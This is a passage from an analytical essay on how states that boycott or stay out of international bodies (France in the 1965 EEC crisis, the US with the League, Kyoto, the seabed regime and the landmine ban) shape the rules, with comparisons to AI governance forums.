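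France needed the Community too. Its largest farmers' federation, which feared for its subsidies, urged members to vote against de Gaulle in the presidential election that December. Farmers made up about a fifth of the electorate. De Gaulle took only 44% in the first round, and before the second round he signalled that France would accept an invitation to talks. The Five had meanwhile signed a secret pledge not to change the treaty and had shown it to the French. The boycott therefore stopped most legislation but did not win the "comprehensive revision" of the treaty that the French foreign minister had demanded in October.

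### The Luxembourg Compromise and its long effect

The six governments agreed on a text in Luxembourg on 29 January 1966, which is reprinted in Hansard (1974), the record of the British Parliament. When a majority could decide a matter that affected a member's "very important interests", the ministers would try "within a reasonable time" to find a solution that all could accept. The French delegation added that in such cases discussion must continue until everybody agreed. The six noted that they disagreed about what should happen if they could not reach agreement, but that this need not stop them from resuming work.

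A British minister told Parliament in 1974 that the compromise was only a practical understanding and had changed no article of the treaties. The Dutch foreign minister called the result a draw. But France had won something more definite on agriculture, because the six also proposed to settle the farm fund and several common prices "by common consent", so that a majority could not decide the questions that had started the crisis.

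Governments soon extended the understanding far beyond vital interests and used it as a general veto, even on minor issues (CVCE, 2013). Van Middelaar reports that they formally invoked it only about ten times in fifteen years, but that almost any objection could halt a discussion. By one Belgian diplomat's count, the Council held between six and ten votes from 1966 to 1974, about 35 in the next five years and about 90 from 1980 to 1984.

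This began to change on 18 May 1982, when Britain tried to block that year's farm prices. It had already agreed to them but wanted concessions on the budget. The Belgian chairman called a vote anyway and Britain lost, with France on the winning side. In July 1987 the Single European Act, the first major revision of the Treaty of Rome, extended majority voting, and new rules soon obliged the chair to call a vote whenever most ministers wanted one. On this account, France's seven-month absence held back majority voting for sixteen to twenty-one years.

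Golub and Ovádek dispute that account. They argue that counting votes is misleading because a minister who expects to lose will often give way before anyone calls a vote. They report no obvious lasting fall in the rate at which the Community adopted laws after 1965. Golub had already argued in *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (1999), using data from 1974 to 1995, that scholars had greatly overstated the compromise's effect. This is a serious objection to the claim that the veto paralysed the Community, but a weaker one to the claim that France gained influence, since ministers can keep passing laws at the usual rate while softening each one to get everyone's agreement.

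### When an empty chair gives leverage

A boycott gives a state leverage when the other members cannot act without it. Otherwise, the state gives up its vote, and its veto if it has one, for nothing. The other five EEC members legally needed France until the end of 1965. In January 1966 they had the votes to proceed without it, but in practice they could not run a common market against France. The Security Council did not need the Soviet Union legally or practically in 1950, because its members read the Charter as allowing them to proceed and the United States supplied the command and most of the troops from outside Korea.

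Readers can miss this difference when both kinds of rule are called "consensus." The EEC's unanimity rule required each member to take part, at least through a representative. Under the usual consensus rule, an absent state cannot object, which is why a departure allowed a stricter text in the seven-state model.

None of the main forums that handle AI gives an absent state the legal power France had in 1965. The General Assembly counts only members who are present and voting. Where UN negotiators work by consensus, as in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the United States or China has to attend to block a text. A national body that skips an ISO ballot gives up a vote that could have helped block the standard, and a state that stays away from an AI summit only withholds its own signature. Either country would forfeit its veto by staying away from the Security Council, which may be one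 reason American officials speak there but skipped the launch of the Global Dialogue, where they had no veto. Any leverage from an American boycott of these forums therefore has to come from the other members' practical need for American help. That leverage is probably greatest in the network of testing institutes, whose other members can agree on a joint test without Washington but can't run it on American companies' unreleased models unless those companies cooperate.

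## Members weaken their own commitments: the League of Nations and the Kyoto Protocol

The United States never joined the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War founded in 1920 to prevent another, so it had no vote there to give up. Most League decisions needed the agreement of every member represented at the meeting, so the seven-state model would suggest stricter rules without the United States. Instead, the members spent much of the next fifteen years loosening the duties they had accepted and refusing new ones. One reason was that they expected enforcing the League's rules to cost them money while American firms went on trading with the offender. In the model, weakening rules for this reason is called defensive weakening.

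After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2001, the countries that stayed in also weakened their own obligations. Cost mattered too, but the treaty's rule for taking effect probably mattered more, because the American departure gave a few other countries the power to keep the treaty from taking effect.

### Exceptions for the American Senate

President Woodrow Wilson helped write the League's founding treaty, the Covenant, in Paris in early 1919. It needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate, but in March more than a third of the incoming senators declared the draft unacceptable. Wilson went back to Paris and obtained changes meant to win them over, which appear in the annotated text in the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations*. Article 21 protected "regional understandings like the Monroe doctrine", the American policy of keeping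 European powers out of the Western Hemisphere. Article 15 barred the League's executive body, the Council, from making recommendations on matters solely within one party's domestic jurisdiction, a limit senators wanted mainly for immigration and tariffs. Article 1 let a member withdraw after two years' notice if it had met its obligations.

Despite the changes, the Senate rejected the treaty on 19 November 1919, by 55 votes to 39 with a list of reservations drawn up under Henry Cabot Lodge, the chairman of its foreign relations committee, and by 53 to 38 without them. On 19 March 1920 senators voted 49 to 35 for the version with reservations, seven votes short of the two-thirds required. Wilson had urged Democrats to vote against any version with Lodge's reservations, and enough of them did to defeat it.

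The League kept the clauses anyway. According to the State Department's list of members, seventeen states withdrew before the League dissolved, including Japan, Germany and Italy. But the withdrawal clause probably did little harm by itself. Germany stopped taking part as soon as it gave notice in October 1933, two years before its membership formally ended, so a stricter clause would hardly have kept it participating.

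### Sanctions at each member's discretion

Under Article 16, the League's main threat against aggressors, members promised to immediately cut off trade and finance with any member that went to war in breach of the Covenant. They also promised to prevent dealings between that country's nationals and those of any other state, "whether a Member of the League or not". Taken literally, this required them to stop Americans from trading with an aggressor, by blockade if necessary.

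In October 1921 the League's Assembly, in which every member had a vote, adopted nineteen resolutions on how to apply the article. Papers Past's *Economic Sanctions*, a newspaper report from December 1935, reprints them. Each member would decide for itself whether another had broken the Covenant. The Council would recommend a starting date for sanctions and could let some states delay theirs. Pressure would start mildly and increase, and civilian food supplies would be cut only if other measures were clearly inadequate. "Efforts" should be made to secure the cooperation of non-members. New Zealand's report on the session, held by the National Library of New Zealand, said the Covenant article's wording had seemed "fairly definite".

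The Assembly meant the resolutions to serve only until members ratified formal amendments to Article 16. Those amendments never took effect, so the provisional guidance still applied when Italy invaded Ethiopia fourteen years later.

American absence was only part of the reason League members weakened their commitment to sanctions. Germany and Russia were also outside the League. Small countries feared losing trade with a powerful neighbour whether or not the United States joined, and the permission to delay sanctions addressed that fear.

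The dispute over Article 10 also began before anyone knew that the United States would stay out. The article required members to "respect and preserve" one another's territory against external aggression. Canada's prime minister, Robert Borden, objected to it in Paris in March 1919, when Wilson was still expected to bring the United States in. In 1923 Canada proposed a resolution that would let each member's own constitutional authorities decide how far it had to use its armed forces. Only Persia voted against the resolution, but that was enough to defeat it under the unanimity rule. Because 29 states had voted for it, threatened countries could no longer safely rely on a stricter reading of the article. The resolution resembled one of Lodge's reservations, which would have left the same decision to Congress, so most of the voting members were ready to give themselves the exception that the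 Senate had demanded for the United States.

### The Geneva Protocol of 1924

The clearest evidence of American influence from outside concerns the Geneva Protocol of October 1924, a treaty meant to make the League stricter. The Covenant allowed states to go to war if the Council could not agree on a dispute and three months had passed. The Protocol would have closed this gap with compulsory arbitration. The Covenant also kept the League out of domestic questions, and the Protocol would have let the World Court decide whether a dispute was really domestic. A state that refused these procedures would automatically have counted as the aggressor and faced sanctions. A disarmament conference was to follow in June 1925 if enough states ratified the Protocol.

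Ramsay MacDonald's Labour government had helped launch the idea, but the Conservatives took office in November 1924 and asked for time. Seventeen countries, including France, had signed by the following March, according to Hansard (1925). Britain had the largest navy in the League and would have had to carry out most blockades.

On 5 January 1925 the British ambassador, Sir Esme Howard, asked the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, what he thought of the protocol. Howard said that Britain might have to blockade some country and "come into antagonism" with American interests. Hughes replied that his government had always insisted on the rights of neutrals and would continue to. He also saw the protocol as a possible "concert against the United States", according to his own record of the meeting, the US State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation*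 (1925). But he made no demand, and told Howard that Britain should judge the protocol by its own interests and must not suggest that Washington had approved any change.

Hughes was less neutral than this sounds. *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1924* (Burks, 1959) also uses Howard's account of his talks with Hughes. In that account, Hughes hoped that the protocol "would die a natural death" and warned that America might come to see the League as a potential enemy. American officials worried chiefly about their freedom to intervene in the Caribbean. Still, it was Britain that kept asking for the American view, five times by Burks's count.

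The New Zealand House of Representatives' *Protocol for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* (1925) includes telegrams in which the self-governing dominions of the British Empire gave their own reasons to hesitate. South Africa feared that the protocol would make it harder for the United States to join the League and would turn the League into an alliance. Australia wanted to know Washington's "real opinion" before the empire settled its policy. Canada, in a message held by the National Library of New Zealand (1925), cited the effect of American non-participation on any attempt at sanctions, "particularly so in the case of contiguous countries like Canada". New Zealand objected mainly to the World Court's powers and to the speed of the drafting, which took about three weeks.

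Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, announced in Geneva on 12 March that Britain rejected the protocol. According to a press report in Papers Past, he said that economic sanctions might have been an incalculably powerful weapon, but "the mere existence of powerful economic communities outside the League changed all that". Twelve days later, he also told the House of Commons that the protocol suited states with armies and land frontiers rather than a naval power (Hansard), and that Britain's experts thought the country would need larger forces to meet the obligations (Hansard).

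Burks concludes that American opposition reinforced Britain's decision to reject the protocol but did not determine it. The protocol would have committed Britain to defend the whole settlement of 1919, including frontiers it did not want to fight for. He adds that without American opposition the cabinet would have had to think harder about amending the text instead of rejecting it. That effect is modest, but the difference between an amended treaty and no treaty mattered a good deal to the countries that had signed.

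Britain also found the American position convenient. In April, after Britain had already rejected the protocol, Howard asked the new secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, for a public American statement against it. Chamberlain wanted the statement to influence the next Assembly. A member's complaints about an absent power are imperfect evidence of its own motives, because blaming that power lets the member refuse a commitment without appearing to oppose the aim.

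An earlier failure supports Burks's reading. In 1923 the League proposed a Treaty of Mutual Assistance, which the United States declined to sign but did not actively oppose. Britain's Labour government, which later backed the protocol, still rejected the treaty. In October 1925 Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Belgium settled for the Locarno treaties, which guaranteed Germany's western frontiers and left out most of the world. The American government praised the treaties. Eduard Beneš, the Czechoslovak foreign minister and one of the protocol's main drafters, complained that disarmament had become an "essentially European question".

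### American delegates in Geneva

The United States took part in League work that involved no duty to enforce sanctions. In 1921 the Senate forbade American representation on any body set up under the peace treaty without an act of Congress, but the government got around this by using unofficial observers and by sending delegates to separate conferences.

American delegates joined the League's discussions on opium in 1923. At the Geneva opium conference of 1924–25 they demanded that countries limit production to medical and scientific needs, and walked out when the others would not agree. The conference adopted a weaker convention without them, and the United States never joined it. But it supplied statistics to the board the convention created, an American sat on that board, and in 1932 the United States ratified a further treaty limiting the manufacture of narcotics. The United States had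 wanted the stricter rule, so its departure did not make it easier for the others to adopt one.

The United States also attended a 1925 conference on the arms trade, where its delegates proposed the gas ban that became a different Geneva Protocol. The Senate took almost fifty years to approve it. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a 2026 history of the ban, notes that most countries and legal scholars now regard it as binding even on states that never joined.

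American participation did not always help. Late in 1925 the League invited the United States to join the commission preparing a disarmament conference. According to Burks, Beneš expected the commission to fail because of American participation. France wanted to discuss navies as well as armies, and Britain would discuss navies only if the Americans were there.

### Oil for Italy

The sanctions article faced its hardest test when Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. The Council found within days that Italy had broken the Covenant. Members banned arms sales and loans to Italy and stopped buying most of its goods, but they never banned the sale of oil, which the Italian army needed.

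American oil exports were an obvious obstacle to a League oil embargo on Italy. The American neutrality law of 1935 covered arms but not oil, and shipments to Italy rose despite a public appeal from Secretary of State Cordell Hull. A League committee of experts reported in February 1936 that an embargo could take effect in about three and a half months if the United States held its exports to their earlier level. Without that limit, an embargo would mainly make oil more expensive and harder for Italy to obtain.

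Historians who blame Britain and France have a strong reply. In December 1935 the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French premier, Pierre Laval, secretly agreed to offer Mussolini much of Ethiopia. Laval wanted Italy as an ally against Germany, and British commanders did not want a war in the Mediterranean. Britain also left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships, a decision that had nothing to do with American oil. When Hoare's successor, Anthony Eden, backed an oil embargo in March 1936, the French foreign minister asked for a delay. Germany sent troops into the Rhineland five days later, and the League dropped the proposal.

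American absence made sanctions less likely to work and gave reluctant governments a respectable excuse for holding back. Britain and France also passed up measures within their own power, so American absence alone did not doom the League. American membership might not have helped either. The Congress that passed the neutrality law would probably have told an American delegate to oppose an embargo, and a delegate with a seat on the Council could have done more to obstruct one than the United States could from outside.

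### Kyoto and the 55% rule

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries in 2008–12. The United States was to emit 7% less than in 1990, Japan and Canada 6% less and the European Community 8% less, while Russia could return to its 1990 level. Developing countries had no limits, although the US Senate had voted unanimously a few months earlier to reject any climate treaty that exempted them. President George W. Bush abandoned the protocol in March 2001.

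The Kyoto Protocol could still take effect without the United States. Article 25 required at least 55 states to ratify, including industrialised countries that together accounted for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A table attached to the Kyoto conference's report puts the United States at 36.1% of the group's total, Russia at 17.4%, Japan at 8.5%, Canada at 3.3% and Australia at 2.1%. The combinations below are calculated from the tonnages in that table.

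| Countries that stay out | Share of 1990 emissions left | Can the treaty take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, Japan, Canada and Australia | 68.6% | Yes |
| United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |
| United States and Japan | 55.3% | Yes, barely |
| United States, Japan and Canada | 52.0% | No |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% | Yes |
| United States, Australia and Japan | 53.2% | No |

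While the United States was expected to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, Russia, Japan, Canada and Australia could not have blocked it even by refusing together. Once the United States left, Russia could block it alone, and Japan could block it with either Canada or Australia. After Australia announced in June 2002 that it would not ratify, Japan could also block it alone.

Because the largest emitter had left, the protocol could not take effect without certain smaller ones. An AI treaty would carry the same risk if it could take effect only once its members held a set share of the world's computing power. The more of that power an absent state held, the more the next largest holder could ask for in return for signing.

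### What the remaining countries obtained

Negotiators had failed to settle the protocol's detailed rules at The Hague in November 2000, when the United States was still taking part. They tried again in Bonn in July 2001. *Striking a New Deal on Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the American delegation there as "demurring but not interfering". By contrast, Washington would later put pressure on other governments over shipping emissions.

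Two questions had divided the Europeans from Japan, Canada, Australia and Russia. One was how much credit a country could claim for the carbon that its forests and farmland (known as sinks) absorbed. The other was whether countries could freely buy unused emission rights. The European Union wanted to leave sinks out of the first period and to cap the trade in rights, but it gave way on both.

The Bonn agreement let Japan claim up to 13 million tonnes of carbon a year for managing its forests, Canada up to 12 million, and Germany up to 1.24 million. Russia received 17.6 million and objected, and in November negotiators in Marrakesh raised its allowance to 33 million. *Climate Politics From Kyoto to Bonn* (Böhringer, 2001) argues that only these European concessions rescued the protocol.

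*The Dismantling of a Breakthrough*, by Böhringer and Vogt, combines estimates of the new sink credits with an economic model of trade and energy use to show how much each target fell and how the American exit changed the cost of meeting it. The costs below are losses of private consumption per person in 2010, in 1997 dollars. The first two cost columns assume that countries cannot trade emission rights, while the last allows trading and includes the sink credits.

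| Region | Target compared with 1990, before and after sink credits | Cost with the US, original targets | Cost without the US, original targets | Cost without the US, final terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | −6.0%, then +7.9% | $162 | $68 | $15 |
| Japan | −6.0%, then −0.8% | $53 | $67 | $9 |
| Europe | −7.8%, then −5.2% | $23 | $31 | $8 |
| Australia and New Zealand | +6.8%, then +10.2% | $114 | $107 | $28 |
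| Former Soviet Union | 0.0%, then +6.4% | $12 | $9 | Gain of $5 |

For Japan and Europe, the table supports defensive weakening. The same targets would have cost them more after the Americans left, because world fuel prices would have fallen less and both import fuel. Bargaining power explains the concessions Canada won better than fear of the extra burden does. Canada exports fuel, so the American exit more than halved its expected cost, yet it won the largest relaxation of all. It could not have blocked the treaty alone, but its large forests gave it more credit to claim, and the Europeans could not risk losing it while Japan was undecided.

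These countries, like the United States, had already wanted generous rules before March 2001. The Bonn agreement gave them much of what the American delegation had sought at The Hague, but by then the United States was outside the treaty.

### How much the treaty lost

The largest loss came directly from the United States staying out. The collapse of industry after 1990 had left Russia, Ukraine and eastern Europe with far more emission rights than they would use, a surplus that critics called "hot air". Böhringer and Vogt projected that this surplus would be 376 million tonnes of carbon in 2010, while the other remaining countries would together have to cut 344 million tonnes. Those countries could have met their original targets just by buying the surplus, even without the new sink credits. If the United States had taken part, its required cut of 556 million tonnes would have used up the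 surplus and made real reductions necessary as well.

Sink credits made the gap wider. They lowered the cuts required of the buyers to 285 million tonnes and raised the surplus to 451 million. But the sellers would not necessarily offer all of it, since they could earn more by keeping permits scarce. Böhringer and Vogt's model includes this behaviour for the former Soviet Union, so some reduction survives in their results:

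| Version of the treaty | Cut in global emissions in 2010 |
|---|---|
| Original targets, United States inside, no trading | 9.6% |
| The same without the United States | 2.8% |
| With the new sink credits | 2.3% |
| With unrestricted trading as well | 0.7% |

About three-quarters of the total decline comes from the missing American cuts and about a quarter from the concessions. The concessions still removed three-quarters of the small reduction the remaining countries would have achieved. *Evaluating the Bonn–Marrakesh agreement* (Den Elzen and De Moor, 2002) also found that the American withdrawal had by far the greatest effect. It estimated that the decisions on sinks would leave the other industrialised countries' emissions about 0.5% below the base year instead of more than 4%.

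The comparison with 9.6% probably exaggerates the effect of the American absence, because the original protocol already allowed some trading and the American government had pressed for easy terms on trading and sinks. Böhringer and Vogt estimate that emissions would have fallen by 4.4% if the United States had complied with the final terms, so its absence lowered the reduction by 3.7 percentage points, not 8.9. Even this figure assumes that the United States would have ratified the protocol and then kept its promise. Böhringer and Vogt doubt that it would have ratified. They estimate that the final terms would have cost Americans $49 per person, while Swiss voters in a 1994 survey were willing to pay about $17. A Swiss survey is a rough guide to American opinion, but the Senate's unanimous vote also suggests that ratification was unlikely.

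The US withdrawal also removed the largest expected buyer from the market for emission permits. *Estimates of the Costs of Kyoto Marrakesh Versus the McKibbin Wilcoxen Blueprint* cites estimates that the withdrawal and the sink credits together cut the permit price by between 14% and 85%. In *Economic consequences of the US withdrawal from the Kyoto/Bonn Protocol*, Buchner, Carraro and Cersosimo (2002) focused on the permit market and technical change, which they considered the main influences on the members' costs. Cheap permits give companies less reason to develop cleaner technology, so the withdrawal could slow innovation in the countries that stayed.

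The National Interest's *Bonn Voyage* argued that Bush's abrupt rejection of the protocol united the other governments and was perhaps the decisive reason for the agreement at Bonn. This is compatible with the estimates, since governments more determined to save the treaty could also have accepted weaker terms. Böhringer thought even a symbolic treaty might make later, stricter commitments easier.

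The Europeans still had to wait for Russia to ratify the protocol. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said his country would move faster towards ratifying. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol took effect on 16 February 2005, almost four years after the United States abandoned it.

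## Rewritten for the absentee or hardened without it: seabed mining and landmines

The Kyoto members softened a treaty that a few governments could still block. In 1994, supporters of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea went further and rewrote a finished treaty that was about to take effect anyway. The United States had refused to sign it in 1982 because of its rules on deep seabed mining, and the new text dropped or weakened almost every rule the United States had objected to. In 1997, the United States asked for exceptions to a ban on anti-personnel landmines, but the other governments refused and adopted a much stricter text than the great powers had ever accepted.

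American delegates attended the negotiations on both seabed mining and landmines, stated their terms and failed to secure them. What happened afterwards depended mainly on whether each treaty's supporters needed something only the reluctant states could supply.

### The objections of 1982

The Convention on the Law of the Sea covers most of what states do at sea, including navigation and fishing. Its Part XI deals with the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, which the UN General Assembly had declared the common heritage of mankind in 1970. Parts of that seabed are covered with potato-sized lumps, called nodules, that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. Part XI created an International Seabed Authority to license mining companies. It also gave the Authority its own mining company, the Enterprise, which many developing countries saw as the start of a new economic order.

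The conference adopted the convention on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela joined the United States in voting against it, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Law of the Sea Treaty* (1982). Most of industrial western Europe and the Eastern bloc abstained, while France, Canada and Japan voted in favour.

President Ronald Reagan announced on 9 July 1982 that the United States would not sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1982), he accepted the parts on navigation and most of the rest, but objected to the mining rules. He said they would deter companies from developing the seabed, give the United States too little say, let amendments bind it without its approval, force companies to share technology and fail to assure qualified miners of access. He added that the states that had voted no or abstained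 produced more than 60% of the world's output and paid more than 60% of the UN's contributions. He conceded that nobody yet had a commercial reason to mine the seabed.

Some of the rules served their own aims poorly. Part XI capped seabed production at 60% of the trend growth in the world's nickel output, to protect developing countries that mined the same metals on land. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994) pointed out that developing countries produced only 27% of the world's nickel and 28% of its manganese, so the cap mostly protected mines in richer countries. Developing countries did produce 74% of the cobalt, but the cap would not have helped cobalt producers much, because a single seabed mine could supply more than a fifth of world consumption.

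### What the 1994 agreement changed

*The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (Oxman, 1994) matches each American objection with the clause that addressed it. The table draws on this comparison and the Commission's.

| Subject | Text of 1982 | Agreement of 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Production | A cap tied to growth in nickel output | No cap; ordinary trade rules on subsidies apply, and states may not favour either seabed or land minerals |
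| Technology | Miners had to offer their technology to the Enterprise, and to developing countries that applied for a contract, on fair commercial terms | No such duty; buyers use the open market or joint ventures |
| Votes in the 36-member Council | Two-thirds or three-quarters for most decisions of substance; no guaranteed American seat | Two-thirds, but a majority in any one of four groups of states can block; a seat for the world's largest economy |
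| The Enterprise | Member states lent it half the cost of its first mine, free of interest | No duty to fund it; it starts with joint ventures and follows the same rules as private miners |
| Fees | $1 million a year from each miner | An annual fee only after commercial production starts, at a level the Council sets |
| Amendments | A review conference could change the system by a three-quarters majority | No review conference; the Council must first agree on any amendment |

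The new voting system gave the industrial countries power to block decisions and to push mining applications through. It divides the Council into four groups, called chambers. Large consumers of the metals, large investors in seabed mining and major exporters that mine on land each have a four-seat chamber, and the remaining developing countries on the Council form the fourth. Oxman expected the industrial countries to control the consumers' and investors' chambers, so any three of them in either chamber could block most decisions. They could also push through a mining application recommended by the Authority's technical commission, because the Council has to approve it unless two-thirds of those voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. If the Council doesn't act within the deadline, normally 60 days, the application passes.

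Reagan had wanted the Senate to approve every amendment, but the United States got less than that. Oxman writes that nobody could amend the mining rules without American consent, while the European Commission notes that an amendment takes effect for every party a year after three-quarters of them have ratified it. Both statements can be true because the Council must agree by consensus before an amendment can go forward, so a state with a seat can block it there. A state that lets the amendment pass cannot opt out later, and under the new text an American delegate's silence could be enough to let one through.

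The developing countries kept the principle of common heritage and, at least in name, the Enterprise, though the Authority's secretariat would do its work for the time being. They also kept a fund for poor countries that seabed mining might hurt, but only miners' payments and donations could finance it. In the debate recorded by the UN General Assembly (1994), one delegate was especially pleased that the compromises had not eroded the common heritage. The European Commission, however, told its member governments that some of the old language would remain "without any undesirable consequences".

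More than fifty countries had already ratified the convention and did not want to reopen it, so the negotiators chose a name that presented the new agreement as meant only to "implement" Part XI. But the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) prevails over Part XI wherever the two conflict, and it lists many articles that "shall not apply".

### Why the supporters gave way

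For seven years the American refusal to sign changed nothing. In *Resolution and Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, Anderson (1995), who was a legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, describes a preparatory commission that could make no real progress on the mining rules while developing countries kept ratifying. In August 1989 the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN, offered to talk without preconditions. Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar opened informal consultations in July 1990, and the United States took part even though it had not signed.

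The delay suggests that American absence was not enough by itself. The other industrial countries were at least as important. Britain and Germany had also refused to sign, and most of the rest had signed but would not ratify. When the European Community signed in 1984, it declared that several of its members saw "considerable deficiencies and flaws" in Part XI. Of the 61 states that had ratified by July 1994, the Commission counted all but Iceland, Malta and the former Yugoslavia as developing countries.

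The sixtieth ratification, in November 1993, meant that the convention would take effect a year later, and those 61 states would then face the large cost of funding the Authority and lending money to the Enterprise. Anderson notes that the first sixty ratifiers paid only a small part of the UN's budget. The industrial countries also had most of the mining expertise. Of the thirteen states that counted as investors in seabed mining, ten were developed countries, and the others were China, India and South Korea.

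Economic opinion had changed too. The General Assembly's resolution says that "a growing reliance on market principles" had made it necessary to re-examine Part XI. Governments in many countries had been turning towards markets during the 1980s, and by 1994 few still wanted production quotas or an international state mining company. The collapse of communism in eastern Europe cannot be the whole explanation, since the Group of 77 made its offer before the Berlin Wall fell.

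The concessions had also become easier to make. According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*, commercial mining was no longer likely before the next century, so the developing countries were giving up a share of profits that nobody expected soon. On production limits, compensation and miners' payments, the negotiators agreed only on general principles and left the detailed rules until mining was close.

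The European Commission thought the developing countries agreed to change Part XI only because of the new economic and political climate and the cost of going ahead alone. The Commission spoke for countries that had held out, so it had reason to see the outcome as a necessity, but its explanation fits the timing. Anderson gives more credit to individual negotiators. He calls the "boat paper", a compromise drafted by a small group from both camps in 1993, the decisive turning point. The General Assembly adopted the final agreement on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none. Russia, one of seven states that abstained, complained that the new terms for early investors favoured the United States.

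The developing countries had more than promises to rely on, because the agreement could take effect only after forty states had accepted it, including seven of the thirteen investor states, at least five of them developed. If too few investors joined by 16 November 1998, the provisional use of the new rules would end. But the condition could be met without the United States. Anderson pointed out that the six European Union members on the list plus Canada, China or India would be enough.

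The rewriting was therefore a concession to the industrial countries as a group, with a few clauses for the United States in particular. The United States received the seat for the largest economy, and the agreement recognised the money that American mining consortia had spent exploring the seabed. There is no evidence in the record that the Group of 77 would have given up the production cap or the technology clause for the United States alone.

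### The United States stays out anyway

The agreement took effect in July 1996. The United States had signed it and applied it provisionally, but provisional membership of the Authority could not last beyond November 1998. The Senate has never approved the convention, so the seat that the negotiators created for the United States has been empty since 1998.

Reagan may not have been satisfied by any change to Part XI. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* quotes his diary entry for 29 June 1982, which records a decision not to sign "even without seabed mining provisions". That January he had publicly promised to support ratification if the conference met six objectives, all about mining. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had*, which favours joining, replies that his 1983 ocean policy adopted the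 rest of the convention as American policy. That shows he liked those rules, but a government can follow them without accepting the convention's institutions.

Members trying to win back an absent state can only address the objections it has raised. If it has other reasons for staying out, they may make every concession it asked for and gain nothing. The Group of 77 had some protection against this, because its concessions also brought in Europe and Japan.

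The United States now uses its freedom outside the treaty to issue its own mining licenses. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which Congress had intended as a stopgap until a treaty took over. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unleashes America’s Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (2025) described the aim as American leadership in seabed minerals "both within and beyond national jurisdiction".

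The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary to explore the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, an area of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico that the Seabed Authority regulates. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration certified an exploration application, and two conservation groups sued on 30 September 2026. One of the groups said the agency had withheld the documents the public needed to comment, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). On 9 November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December on both an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

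The government also awarded its first seabed exploration leases in November, to a company that had bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres. Tomassoni (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* that the leases are in American federal waters, where the Seabed Authority has no jurisdiction.

The United States has thus obtained milder rules for other countries without accepting any itself. But the Seabed Authority, which has not yet authorised any commercial mining, is still working on the rules for it, and the United States has no vote on them. An American licence may also be less secure for US companies than one from the Authority, because the convention bars its parties from recognising mining rights claimed outside its system.

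### Landmines: four requests and four refusals

In May 1996 a conference that included the United States, Russia and China agreed by consensus on new limits for landmines, but not a ban. Anti-personnel mines had to be detectable, and those outside marked and guarded minefields had to destroy or deactivate themselves. Governments could take up to nine years to comply with some of these rules.

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed the consensus forum by inviting governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. To take full part in the final negotiations, held in Oslo in September 1997, states had to endorse the aim of a ban. A two-thirds majority could settle disputes. Russia and China stayed out. The United States joined in August, two weeks before the conference opened, and arrived with a list of changes it wanted.

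| American request | Treaty text |
|---|---|
| An exception for mines defending South Korea | A ban "under any circumstances", with no reservations |
| A delay of up to nine years before parts of the ban applied | The treaty takes effect about six months after the fortieth ratification, and each party has four years to destroy its stocks |
| Permission for mixed systems, which scatter anti-personnel mines among anti-tank mines to protect them | Anti-tank mines may carry devices that stop people tampering with them, but separate anti-personnel mines are illegal |
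| A right to withdraw when national security required it, even in wartime | Six months' notice, and a state at war when the notice expires must stay in until the war ends |

By the last days of the negotiations, the American delegation had narrowed its demands. President Bill Clinton said on 17 September that the United States now asked only for time to replace the mines protecting its troops and permission to keep its anti-tank systems. The other governments refused and adopted the treaty the next day. In December, 122 states signed it in Ottawa.

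The two landmine texts are a good test of the model's prediction of a stricter text because they cover the same weapon and are only sixteen months apart. Governments agreed to regulate anti-personnel mines when the great powers were present and consensus was required, then banned them under majority rule, with most of the great powers absent or outvoted. The comparison is imperfect because Ottawa's organisers deliberately gathered countries that already wanted a ban. Public pressure had also grown, especially after Diana, Princess of Wales, a well-known campaigner against mines, died the day before the Oslo conference opened.

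The treaty's supporters had little reason to give way. They wanted to stop countries from laying mines and to clear existing ones, mostly in places such as Cambodia, Angola and Mozambique, and they could do both without an American signature. An exception for Korea could also have destroyed the treaty, because any government with a hostile neighbour could have asked for the same. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of private groups that worked closely with the negotiators, had made a ban without exceptions its central demand. Most of America's NATO allies accepted the ban, so the United States was far more isolated than in 1982.

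### How far American practice followed

The political scientist Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that a treaty can change the behaviour of powerful states that reject it. Once most countries treat a weapon as illegitimate, even a government outside the treaty has to justify using it, and may decide that using it is not worth the trouble. Landmines are one of his main cases.

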